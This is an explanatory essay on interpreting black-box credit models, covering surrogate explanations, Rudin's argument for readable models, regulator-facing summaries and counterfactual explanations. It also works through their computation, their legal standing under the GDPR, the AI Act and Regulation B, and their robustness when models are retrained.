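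*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) does provide an algorithm, but for a different task, which is finding a small set of features that nearly determines the black box's output. A set's score is the probability that an applicant drawn at random gets the same output as a second applicant drawn from those with the same values for those features. If the black box refuses 90 percent of the people in every such group, the score is 82 percent (0.9² + 0.1²). The algorithm only needs to query the black box, and with high probability it finds a set whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. In tests on neural networks, it found the best set more often than a program that adds one feature at a time.

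However, the guarantee assumes that the features vary independently, and income, savings and debt do not. The running time also rises steeply with the size of the set. The result is a list of features without rules, so the officer would still need a surrogate to predict a decision.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

If short explanations lose fidelity and long ones overwhelm people, it may be better to use a readable model than to explain a black box. Rudin's argument for this depends on three claims.

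Unfaithful explanations mislead people. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time. A user who can't tell which tenth of cases it gets wrong can't trust the explanation or the model. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such explanatory models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

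The point that an explanation can give the wrong reasons is hard to answer, and the law students who trusted a discriminatory bail model are strong evidence for it. The 90 percent example is weaker, because a loan officer can compare the surrogate's output with the black box's for a given applicant and ignore the explanation if they differ. The reasons may still be wrong even when the outputs agree.

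Rudin also claims that "explanations must be wrong" somewhere, because people could use a completely faithful explanation in place of the black box. Rao similarly proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Under either argument, there could be very few such inputs. A large model may also be simpler than it looks, since hundreds of trees can repeat the same few patterns, but finding out is hard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that even checking whether one given tree is equivalent to a set of trees is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

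This claim applies only to explanations of the whole model. "If debt had been 14, the model would have approved the loan" can be exactly true without being able to replace the model. Explanations of small regions are also easier to keep faithful. In the experiments of *ReasonX* (2026), trees fitted around single cases were small and had high fidelity, while making trees for the whole model smaller reduced their fidelity.

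The remaining claim is that readable models often predict as well as black boxes, at least when the features are meaningful. Besides COMPAS, Rudin cites her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data and improve accuracy by much more than that. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between readability and accuracy. Its own study compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but included no black boxes. On yes-no tasks, no readable method was consistently best, so a lender would have to try several.

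Large benchmarks are less favorable to Rudin. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, scored 1,532. The explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up one curve per feature, scored 1,292, and linear models scored 919. The 240-point gap means LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 80 percent of datasets. The differences in error were smaller than this may suggest. On average, the best method's error was 8 percent lower than LightGBM's, 14 percent lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 31 percent lower than the linear model's.

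Black-box models have improved since then. In an October 2026 ranking in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), a pretrained model called TabFM was 400 points ahead of LightGBM, which means it would win about 10 times out of 11. Linear models were 450 points behind LightGBM.

Some models classed as interpretable are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and contour plots of explainable boosting machines are often so irregular that people can't check them against what they know. Models with Koike's simpler shapes came close to the same accuracy on six datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

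Rudin's claim therefore holds for only some datasets, and a lender can test it on its own records. If the black box clearly predicts repayment better, a lender that insists on a readable model will refuse more people who would have repaid or lend to more who won't.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study this choice from a regulator's point of view. In their mathematical model, a lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator also cares about something else, such as a smaller gap between racial groups. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model and sees only a linear regression of its scores on a few variables. It can dictate the weights in that regression, and the lender then chooses the most accurate model that satisfies them:

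score = (regulator's weights × described variables) + (lender's remainder)

The remainder is the part of the lender's preferred model that no weighted sum of the described variables can reproduce. The regulator cannot control this part.

The regulator could instead ban complex models and dictate a formula that uses only those few variables. This gives full control but loses accuracy. If *L*(*x*) is the score the lender would like to give and *R*(*x*) the score the regulator would like, then allowing complex models is better for the regulator exactly when

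min over *w* of average (*L*(*x*) − *R*(*x*) − *w*·*x*ₛ)² < min over *w* of average (*R*(*x*) − *w*·*x*ₛ)²

Here *x*ₛ stands for the described variables and *w* for their weights. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the description misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple formula misses. A ban makes sense only when the disagreement is harder to describe than the ideal model.

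The regulator should therefore choose the variables that best describe the disagreement. Suppose past defaults account for most of a credit score, and the regulator and lender agree on how to use them but disagree about average credit limits, which differ between racial groups. If the regulator can see only one variable, the highest-fidelity summary will cover past defaults and leave the lender free to use credit limits as it likes. A summary of how the score uses credit limits has lower fidelity but gives the regulator control over the disputed part.

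When the concern is a gap between groups, the best variables are those that predict group membership. If a weighted sum of them predicted it perfectly, the regulator's weights would determine the gap in average scores, and the remainder could not change it, even if the lender wanted to discriminate. With imperfect predictors, such a lender could still discriminate to some extent.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80 percent of the files, using 518 variables, and estimated racial group from names and addresses. The simple formulas and the descriptions each used five variables. Approval required a predicted repayment probability of at least 85 percent. The table gives the differences between non-minority and minority applicants, in percentage points, and the Brier score, for which lower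 is better.

| Model | Gap in approvals | Gap in average score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's free choice | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's five-variable formula | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex model, general description | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted description | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Regulator's five-variable formula | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The general description mostly covered past late payments and debt collections. The targeted one included average credit limits and whether people paid off their cards, and it nearly eliminated the approval gap with almost no further loss of accuracy.

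The paper's introduction states that a very simple model reduces the approval gap "by only 1.0 percentage points". According to the results, 1.0 points is the gap that remains under the regulator's five-variable formula, so the reduction is about 3.5 points. The formula reduced the gap nearly as much as the general description did, and its main disadvantage was lower accuracy.

The near-zero gap also depends on the approval threshold. Under the targeted description, average scores still differed by 4 points, slightly more than under the regulator's simple formula, so a gap in approvals might reappear at another threshold.

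Targeting helped much less in a second test, where the regulator cared about losses in a recession. The Brier score in the recession was 0.1778 when the lender chose freely, 0.1564 with the general description and 0.1555 with the targeted one. Both descriptions relied on similar facts about past credit problems, so choosing between them made little difference.

These results are only limited evidence against Rudin, because a five-variable linear formula is a weak example of a readable model. A linear model with all 518 variables had a Brier score of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934. The five-variable limit therefore caused about 85 percent of the loss in accuracy from using the lender's simple formula, and linearity caused the rest. Blattner and colleagues found that complex models with a description still did better when they raised the limit to 10 or 20 variables, but they did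 not test a points score or an additive model with curves.

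## Counterfactual explanations and how they are computed

A counterfactual explanation can be exactly true of the black box, unlike a short set of rules or a points score, because it describes only one altered case.

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement in two parts. The first part is that the model gave the output *p* because certain features had the values *v₁*, *v₂* and so on. The second is that the model would have given the output *p′* if those features had had the values *v₁′*, *v₂′* and so on, and all the others had stayed the same. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000.

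Most cases have many counterfactuals. For example, the bank would presumably also lend to someone earning £50,000 or £80,000. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change to the input that produces the other output. They call the result the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy.

### Causes, adversarial examples and lists of reasons

A counterfactual is a claim about the model, and it can be true even if the model is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn and would trust them less if they had another star sign, although star signs have no effect on honesty. Likewise, "If debt had been 14, the model would have approved the loan" can be true even if debt has no effect on whether people repay. The statement also holds every other feature fixed, whereas an applicant who uses savings to pay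 off debt changes two features at once.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because a model that correctly links, say, a patient's age, weight and number of pregnancies is very hard to build, and some uses of counterfactuals don't need one. For example, if a clerk typed an applicant's debt as 20 instead of 14, the applicant can use the counterfactual to find the mistyped entry, and correcting it doesn't change the other inputs.

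Much the same calculation can produce an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a model. The change to an image can be so small that people hardly notice it, yet the model gives the image a completely different label. DeepFool, one such attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, which Wachter and colleagues call a counterfactual by a different name. But the standard attacks tend to change many pixels by tiny amounts, and the results seem to fall just outside the range of real images. A loan officer needs a counterfactual that changes only a few features and describes a person who could exist.

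A list of the main reasons for a refusal also differs from a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the lender's average approved applicant has an income of $55,000, savings of $12,000 and debt of $16,000. On the lender's points score, the refused 32-year-old is 80 points behind this average on savings and 20 points behind on both income and debt, so savings would come first in a list of reasons. But under the distance measure that Wachter and colleagues suggest, the closest change that reaches the pass mark could be a higher income.

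### The loss and the distance

To train a model, a program adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the case:

min over *x′*, max over λ of [ λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*) ]

Here *x* is the original case, *x′* the altered one, *f* the model's score and *y′* the target score. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and *d* is the distance between the two cases. The program finds the best *x′* for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

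The distance adds up the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's typical spread:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median value. For incomes of 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, the median is 60. The distances from it are 30, 15, 0, 15 and 30, and their median is 15. If the top earner made 900 instead of 90, the MAD would still be 15, while the standard deviation would be about 16 times as large. But the MAD is zero when more than half of the people have the same value, as with a rare yes-no feature. The formula would then divide by zero, so the program needs another scale for such features.

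### The lender's example

The 32-year-old is 60 points short of the pass mark on the points score, and the three changes worked out earlier would each make up the difference. Suppose the typical spreads are 15 for income, 4 for savings and 8 for debt. The distances are then:

| Change (thousands of dollars) | Typical spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Savings up 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
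| Debt down 12 | 8 | 1.5 |

The closest counterfactual is the one with the higher income. No mixture of changes is closer, because changing income by one typical spread gains 60 points, while changing savings or debt by one typical spread gains only 40. With squared differences, the closest counterfactual would raise income by 7.9, raise savings by 1.4 and cut debt by 2.8. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute differences because these tend to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to explain.

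The result also depends on the value of λ. At λ = 0.001, the best altered case is 8.3 points below the pass mark, and at λ = 0.01 it is 0.8 points below. The search always stops slightly short because the penalty becomes tiny near the target, so for a yes-no decision the program should aim a little above the pass mark.

A $15,000 raise is the closest change by this measure, but many applicants would find it easier to save $6,000. The typical spread measures how much income differs between people, which has little to do with how easily one person can raise it. The ranking is also fragile, since all three changes would tie at 1.5 if the spread of income were $10,000. Wachter and colleagues offer this distance only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

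All three changes are counterfactuals for the points score, but they may not be valid for the black box. Suppose the black box approves the applicant with savings of 10 or a debt of 8, but not with an income of 65. The income change, which is the score's closest counterfactual, is then invalid. Searching the score also misses a closer counterfactual, because the black box already approves the applicant at a debt of 14, a change of 6 and a distance of 0.75. A program should therefore search the black box directly if it can.

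### Law students and patients

Wachter and colleagues first tried their method on the small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They looked for changes that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. With squared distances and no rescaling, the search changed race, recorded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the result closer to the student's original data. This gave one student a grade average of 8.4 and another −1.6, because grades have a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a relatively large change in grades added little to the distance.

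With the MAD distance, the grade averages did not change. One white student would have needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. A Black student would have needed 33.5 instead of 28.0, and would also have had to be white. The counterfactuals changed race for both Black students and for none of the three white students. The changes in race show that the network's output depends on it, but an auditor who saw only the white students' counterfactuals would have found no sign of this. A feature's absence from a counterfactual is therefore no evidence that the model ignores it.

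A second network estimated the risk of diabetes from eight features. The program searched for changes that would give each patient a risk score of 0.5, keeping every value within the range found in the data. For two of the three women in the published examples, changing the insulin level was enough, while the third also needed a different glucose level. All three ended up with a score of 0.51.

### Few changes, realistic cases and changeable features

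Later researchers added that a counterfactual should describe a realistic case and change few features, all of which the person can change. Offering several counterfactuals also helps, since one applicant may find it easier to save and another to pay off debt.

Navas-Palencia (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling*, combines all of these in one calculation. It deals with scorecards, the readable points scores that banks commonly use for consumer loans. A scorecard divides each feature into bands with fixed points, so a counterfactual amounts to choosing at most one new band per feature. The program looks for the choice with the lowest value of

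λ₁(distance from the applicant) + λ₂(distance from typical cases)

The new total must reach the pass mark, no more than a set number of features may change, and features marked as unchangeable must stay the same.

The distance from typical cases is a version of the Mahalanobis distance:

√((*x′* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x′* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the average case, and the matrix Σ describes how the features vary together. If income and savings usually rise together, a high income with low savings counts as far from typical, even when neither value is unusual alone. Navas-Palencia adds up absolute values instead of squares so that a standard solver can handle the problem.

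In one example, the scorecard gave an applicant for a home-equity credit line a default risk of 74.2 percent. Navas-Palencia looked for counterfactuals with a risk below 50 percent and varied the number of features that could change. Lower distances are better in both columns.

| Features changed | Distance from the applicant | Distance from typical cases | Default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.134 | 9.356 | 48.4% |
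| 2 | 1.672 | 7.544 | 43.6% |
| 3 | 1.767 | 5.524 | 47.8% |
| 4 | 1.816 | 5.406 | 48.9% |

The one-feature counterfactual is the simplest and closest of the four but also the least realistic. It raises the share of accounts that the applicant has always paid on time from 83 to at least 97.5 percent. A two-feature counterfactual requires a share of only 91.5 percent, but the applicant's latest credit inquiry must also be at least two months old.

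The fourth change raises the share of available credit that the applicant uses from 28 to at least 31.5 percent, which slightly increases the default risk. The program adds this change only because it makes the altered applicant a little more typical. An applicant who took it as advice would borrow more for no benefit.

Realistic cases can also be useless to the person concerned. On US census data, Navas-Palencia looked for changes that would move an unmarried 22-year-old with a high-school education into the group earning over $50,000. All four alternatives included an age of at least 36, and one also required marriage. Such people exist, but the 22-year-old can't become one of them soon. The user has to tell the program which features can change. Some can change in only one direction, such as education, which can go up but not down.

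### Four ways to search

Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals by following the model's gradient, which shows how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. They started from several random points, because a search can get stuck where every small step makes the result worse. They kept the best result and suggested offering the others as alternatives. This method works for neural networks but fails for boosted trees, whose output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so the gradient is usually zero. Someone who can only query a smooth model could estimate its gradient by changing one feature at a time, but would need to see the score, not just the label.

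Navas-Palencia used integer programming, which expresses the problem as yes-no choices under exact constraints. A solver can then prove that it has found the best counterfactual or that none exists. When Navas-Palencia requested three alternatives for the 22-year-old, with at most two changes each and no repeated combinations or values, the solver proved in 0.1 seconds that this was impossible. When a gradient search fails, a better search might still have succeeded. But integer programming requires the model's formula, so it is more suitable for a bank explaining its own scorecard than for an outsider who can't see inside the model.

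A third approach is to find the nearest real case with the other output. The lender could compare the 32-year-old with the 700 applicants whom the black box approved and show the most similar one. This needs only the recorded outputs, and the result is always valid and realistic. However, the nearest approved applicant may differ in every feature, including age, and showing the record could reveal another customer's data.

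Generative models learn to produce new cases that resemble the data. One kind, the variational autoencoder, compresses each case into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. To find a counterfactual, a program changes these numbers and turns them back into a case, which keeps the features in plausible combinations. Another kind estimates how likely each case is, so a program can search for counterfactuals above a minimum likelihood. With both kinds, the counterfactual is only as realistic as the generative model, and a rare but real kind of applicant may get a very low likelihood.

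### The CEL benchmark

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods on 18 datasets. Ten of the methods explain single cases, and the other four explain groups or whole datasets. The outcomes are categories in 13 datasets and numbers in five. The researchers split each dataset into five parts, trained models on four, explained cases from the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. They used logistic regressions and small neural networks to predict categories, and linear regressions and small neural networks to predict numbers.

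The main comparison of single-case methods covers seven methods on seven datasets. Most of the methods changed the model's output every time. They differed more in the other respects:

| Method | Approach | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| CADEX | Constrained adversarial examples | Closest cases, but less realistic; less reliable on mixed data |
| DiCE | Search for several alternatives together | Fewest changed features, but less realistic |
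| PPCEF | Generative model that estimates likelihood | Realistic and second closest |
| CCHVAE | Variational autoencoder | Realistic, third closest, and fastest at 11.7 seconds |
| CEGP | Search toward typical cases | Few changed features, but slowest at 474.4 seconds |
| SACE | Real cases | Much more distant |
| Artelt | Limits on likelihood | Least consistent at changing the output |

No method was best on every measure. The methods that produced the closest cases and made the fewest changes tended to describe less realistic people, as in the scorecard example. But PPCEF came second for closeness and also did well on realism, so a user may not have to give up much of either.

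The results on realism need some caution. Furman and colleagues measured it with a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how likely a case is. PPCEF also uses one to find its counterfactuals, which probably gives it an advantage, and two of the benchmark's four authors helped develop PPCEF. The paper is also inconsistent, because Furman and colleagues rate PPCEF and CCHVAE highly for realism in the results section but conclude that SACE stays closest to the data.

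For numerical outcomes, the task was to raise the prediction by 20 percent of the outcome's range. The 2017 method was about nine times faster than CEARM, the only other method in that comparison, and gave more realistic cases. Both methods missed the target by an average of about 10 percent of the range, or half of the requested increase. The benchmark did not include boosted trees, so it offers little guidance to a lender that uses them.

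### The legal argument for counterfactuals

Counterfactuals became prominent partly because of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation, because the word appears only in a recital, which is part of the regulation's non-binding introduction. Companies also had reasons to resist such a right, since explaining how a model works could expose trade secrets and few customers would understand the explanation. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it leaves out the model's formula. Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies offer counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favorable or not, even where the law didn't require it.

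The Court of Justice of the European Union has since read the GDPR more broadly. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that people in this position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system used their data and of the result.

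The judgment gives counterfactuals some support. The Court said that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is a good enough explanation. It added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Austrian court still has to decide, so a counterfactual is not automatically enough. People must also be able to understand which of their data the system used, and "If debt had been 14, the model would have approved the loan" doesn't tell them whether the system used their age.

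The explanation must also be faithful to the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. According to the Austrian court, Dun & Bradstreet's information suggested that the woman was creditworthy, although the actual assessment had found the opposite. A company that explains its black box with an inaccurate surrogate could face the same objection. A company also can't refuse to explain just by claiming secrecy. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

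This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But if a loan officer actually weighs each case, the applicant may not have this right.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act would help such applicants because it also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. It entitles the affected person to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't require a counterfactual. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

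It is unclear whether an applicant can use Article 86 yet. Its start date was 2 August 2026, and the July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act did not postpone it. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in most cases until 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses with that later date. Lenders could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until then, while applicants could reply that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86.

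Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, usually no more than four, but not a counterfactual. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, and, as noted earlier, the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used.

A counterfactual probably can't replace this list, because the closest change may leave out the feature that counted most against the applicant. But an applicant who reads on the list that their card balances are too high compared with their credit limits still doesn't know how far the balances would have to fall.

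## What may be inferred from a counterfactual

Suppose the lender tells the refused 32-year-old, "With $6,000 more in savings, you would have gotten the loan." This is true if the black box approves someone with savings of $10,000 and the same age, income and debt. But saving $6,000 takes time, and by then the applicant will be older and may have a different income or debt. To act on the sentence, the applicant has to add some premises:

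- More than $6,000 would also be enough.
- Small changes in other features don't matter.
- Similar people would get the same advice.
- Savings can rise without affecting other features.
- The lender will still use the same model.
- The applicant can afford the change.

The counterfactual can be true even if all of these are false.

### Larger changes, other features and similar people

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns half of these premises into mathematical conditions. In the table, *f* is the model's score, *t* is the score needed for approval, *x* is the refused applicant and *x′* is the counterfactual. A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and a limit can be infinite.

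| Premise | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A larger change would also work | Monotonicity | *f*(*x′* + λ*e*) ≥ *t* for every λ ≥ 0, where *e* adds one dollar of savings |
| Small changes elsewhere don't matter | Stability of the counterfactual | *f*(*z*) ≥ *t* for every case *z* in some box around *x′* |
| Similar people would get the same advice | Stability around the input | *f*(*z*) < *t* ≤ *f*(*z* + *x′* − *x*) for every case *z* in some box around *x* |

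Monotonicity can fail because models learn whatever pattern fits their data. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that favors people who have been in their job for two to four years but not for five or more. Someone who hears that two years would be enough, and waits five to be safe, would be refused again.

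The premise about other features fails if, for example, the lender's model is stricter with people over 40. An applicant who can save only $500 a year needs 12 years to save $6,000 and will be 44 by then. The premise about similar people fails for someone who has only $1,000 in savings. Saving the same $6,000 would bring this person's total to $7,000, which may still be too little.

The closest possible counterfactual is never stable if features can take any value in a range. Every case closer to the applicant still leads to a refusal, and any box around the closest counterfactual contains some of those cases. A lender that wants to give usable advice therefore has to recommend a slightly larger change than the minimum.

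### Explanation cards

An applicant can't check these conditions, but the lender can. Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach to each counterfactual an explanation card that briefly describes the limits within which it holds.

The limits are easy to find if the model is a single decision tree, because each leaf is defined by a range of values for each feature. Suppose the lender uses such a tree, and savings of $10,000 would put the applicant in a leaf for people under 40 with savings of at least $9,000 and debt under $25,000. The tree approves everyone in this leaf, so the advice holds anywhere inside it. The leaf has no upper limit on savings, so saving more than $6,000 would also work.

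The refusal came from a leaf for people under 40 with savings under $9,000 and debt of $15,000 or more. To find out who else could use the same advice, a program shifts the approved leaf's savings range down by $6,000 and keeps the part that overlaps the refused leaf. The overlap contains people under 40 with savings of $3,000 to $9,000 and debt of $15,000 to $25,000. All of them would be refused now but approved with $6,000 more in savings.

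Günther and colleagues made two cards in this way, one for a loan applicant in a German credit dataset and one for a person whom a tree trained on US census data predicts to have a low income.

| | Loan applicant | Person with low predicted income |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested change | Open a savings account and save 100 German marks | Get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25 |
| Larger changes | Any higher savings will do | Longer hours will do, but a degree above a master's may not |
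| Other features | The applicant must not open a checking account; housing and other loans make no difference; a new job might | Marital status makes no difference; a new occupation might |
| Similar people | Under 26.5, no checking account, savings under 100 marks | Aged 33 to 52, bachelor's degree, 25 to 31 hours a week |

Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could undo the benefit of saving. The card's warning about this is cautious, because the card covers only one leaf of the tree, and an applicant who opens an account may land in a neighboring leaf that also leads to approval. The warning about a new job is less helpful, because the applicant doesn't learn which jobs would be a problem.

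Boxes are harder to find for a model that adds up hundreds of trees. A lender could test many altered versions of an applicant and report the range in which the model approved all of them, but the model might still refuse an untested version inside that range. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether their cards prevent misunderstandings and suggest user studies as future work.

### What a counterfactual rules out

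Without such limits, a counterfactual may give no information about any other case. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves this for several broad classes of models.

They start with the class of models that the reader considers possible. This class stands for the reader's background knowledge, for example that the lender uses a tree with at most 10 levels. When the reader learns the applicant's score, the class shrinks to

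{ models *g* in the class with *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) }

The counterfactual shrinks it further, to

{ models *g* in the class with *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) that also approve *x′* }

Nearly any explanation rules out some models, so Günther and colleagues set a stricter test. They draw several applicants at random and consider every combination of scores that the possible models could give them. An explanation is informative if, with nonzero probability, it rules out at least one of these combinations. The reader must therefore learn something about how the model treats other people.

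If a reader knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that its score has no jumps or corners, a counterfactual rules out nothing about the scores of any million other applicants. Whatever scores those applicants have, some differentiable function produces all of them and also approves the counterfactual, because it can rise to a narrow peak there and return to its previous level before it reaches the nearest other applicant. The same is true of trees of unlimited depth, which can give the counterfactual its own small leaf.

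Additional counterfactuals don't help, however many there are, because the function can have a separate peak for each one.

A counterfactual becomes informative if the score can't change abruptly. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number *L* such that

|*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *z* and *x′*)

Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, the model approves anyone above 0, and a change of $1,000 can move the score by at most 0.3. If the lender also reports that the counterfactual has a score of 0.3, the reader can infer that no change of less than $1,000 would bring it down to 0, so savings of $9,500 or $10,500 would also lead to approval. The reader needs to know the score because a score of 0.001 would guarantee approval only for changes of up to about $3.

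Günther and colleagues also show that a counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest one is informative, even for smooth models without further restrictions. The applicant then knows that the model rejects everyone closer to them than the counterfactual, so smaller changes won't work. They still don't know whether $7,000 would also work if $6,000 does. Most search programs can't guarantee the closest counterfactual, since they stop at one that is merely close.

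A counterfactual can be informative in this sense without being useful. For trees with a limited number of levels, it is informative mainly because it uses up one of the available leaves. A two-level tree has at most four leaves, so once the applicant and the counterfactual occupy one each, only two are left for other scores, a fact that a loan officer couldn't use. Conversely, monotonicity alone doesn't make a counterfactual informative, because a randomly drawn applicant almost never matches the counterfactual in everything except savings. But the applicant would very much like to know that higher savings are also enough.

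### Whether real models are that unrestricted

No lender's model is completely unrestricted. Boosted trees have a finite number of thresholds, and the score of an ordinary neural network has a maximum rate of change. But these limits can be too loose to help. Günther and colleagues examine a random forest with only 20 trees, trained on the census data. The forest's counterfactual failed after small changes, and increasing the hours worked reversed the prediction again. The forest wasn't designed to produce this behavior, but one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

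The theorem is also limited to what can be inferred with certainty. A loan officer who has seen many credit models may reasonably expect savings of $10,500 to be as good as $10,000, even if some imaginable model would treat them differently. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work, but their result shows that the officer's confidence has to come from knowledge of credit models rather than from the counterfactual.

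The loan officer can learn more by querying the model with savings of $11,000, $15,000 and $30,000, and then with the same amounts and an age of 34. These queries would quickly reveal a serious failure of monotonicity or stability. The lender could also train a model that never lowers its score when savings rise. Most applicants can do neither, so they depend on what the lender chooses to tell them.

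### Features that change together

A counterfactual changes some features and holds the rest fixed, but people often can't change one feature without affecting others. Barocas and colleagues consider a model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who is told that a higher income would be enough takes a better-paid job, but is refused again because they have worked there for only a few weeks. Another applicant waits for a raise, and may need a smaller one than the counterfactual suggests because their length of employment grows in the meantime. The explanation mentioned only income, so both applicants may be unaware that length of employment counts.

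The lender's applicant could make a similar mistake by borrowing the $6,000. Savings would rise to $10,000, but debt would rise from $20,000 to $26,000. The tree described above guarantees approval only for debt under $25,000.

Causal recourse takes such side effects into account. Instead of looking for an altered case, a program looks for the cheapest action *a* that satisfies

P(approval | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *r*

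Here do(*a*) means that the person carries out the action, and *r* is the required probability of success. On the lender's points score, for example, the applicant would need a $15,000 raise if nothing else changed. But if a $10,000 raise lets the applicant save $2,000, the two changes together add the missing 60 points.

The lender has to know how a raise affects savings, and the records of past applicants don't necessarily show this. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to estimate this effect. One estimates it for the individual but needs a full causal model. The other needs only a diagram of which features affect which, but relies on average effects and is less accurate.

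People also miss their targets. They may save $5,800 instead of $6,000, or a bonus may raise their income more than planned. Günther and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf that a slight change can make a counterfactual invalid. One remedy is to give a range of values instead of a single value. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2024 method for computing regions of counterfactuals that stay valid under small changes.

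### Retrained models

Lenders regularly retrain their models, so a different model may assess an applicant who reapplies after a refusal. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often counterfactuals still lead to the desired decision after the model changes. They trained small neural networks on four datasets and generated counterfactuals with eight methods. They then tested each counterfactual on 25 versions of the network for each of eight kinds of change, such as new training data or a different number of layers.

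When a network of the same size was retrained on the same breast tumor data from different random starting weights, only 50 percent of the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues still received the intended prediction. When Kostrzewa and Zięba instead made small changes to the original network's weights, 96 percent did. Across the datasets, retraining from different starting weights changed only 4.57 percent of predictions for real cases. Counterfactuals probably fail so much more often because the search stops just past the threshold, where two versions of a model are most likely to disagree.

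Robust methods look for counterfactuals that will survive a change in the model. Some have a mathematical guarantee, but only for certain changes. One of these, APΔS, has a guarantee for small changes to the model's weights. On the tumor data, its counterfactuals survived 94 percent of such changes, but only 11 percent of the counterfactuals survived retraining from different starting weights. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, but an applicant who heard that the advice was "guaranteed to be robust" would probably misunderstand it.

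RobX, the most reliable method, has no such guarantee. It adds small random changes to a proposed counterfactual and checks that the score stays high. If it doesn't, RobX moves the counterfactual toward a person in the training data whose approval is more secure. At least 99.4 percent of its counterfactuals remained valid on every dataset and for every kind of model change.

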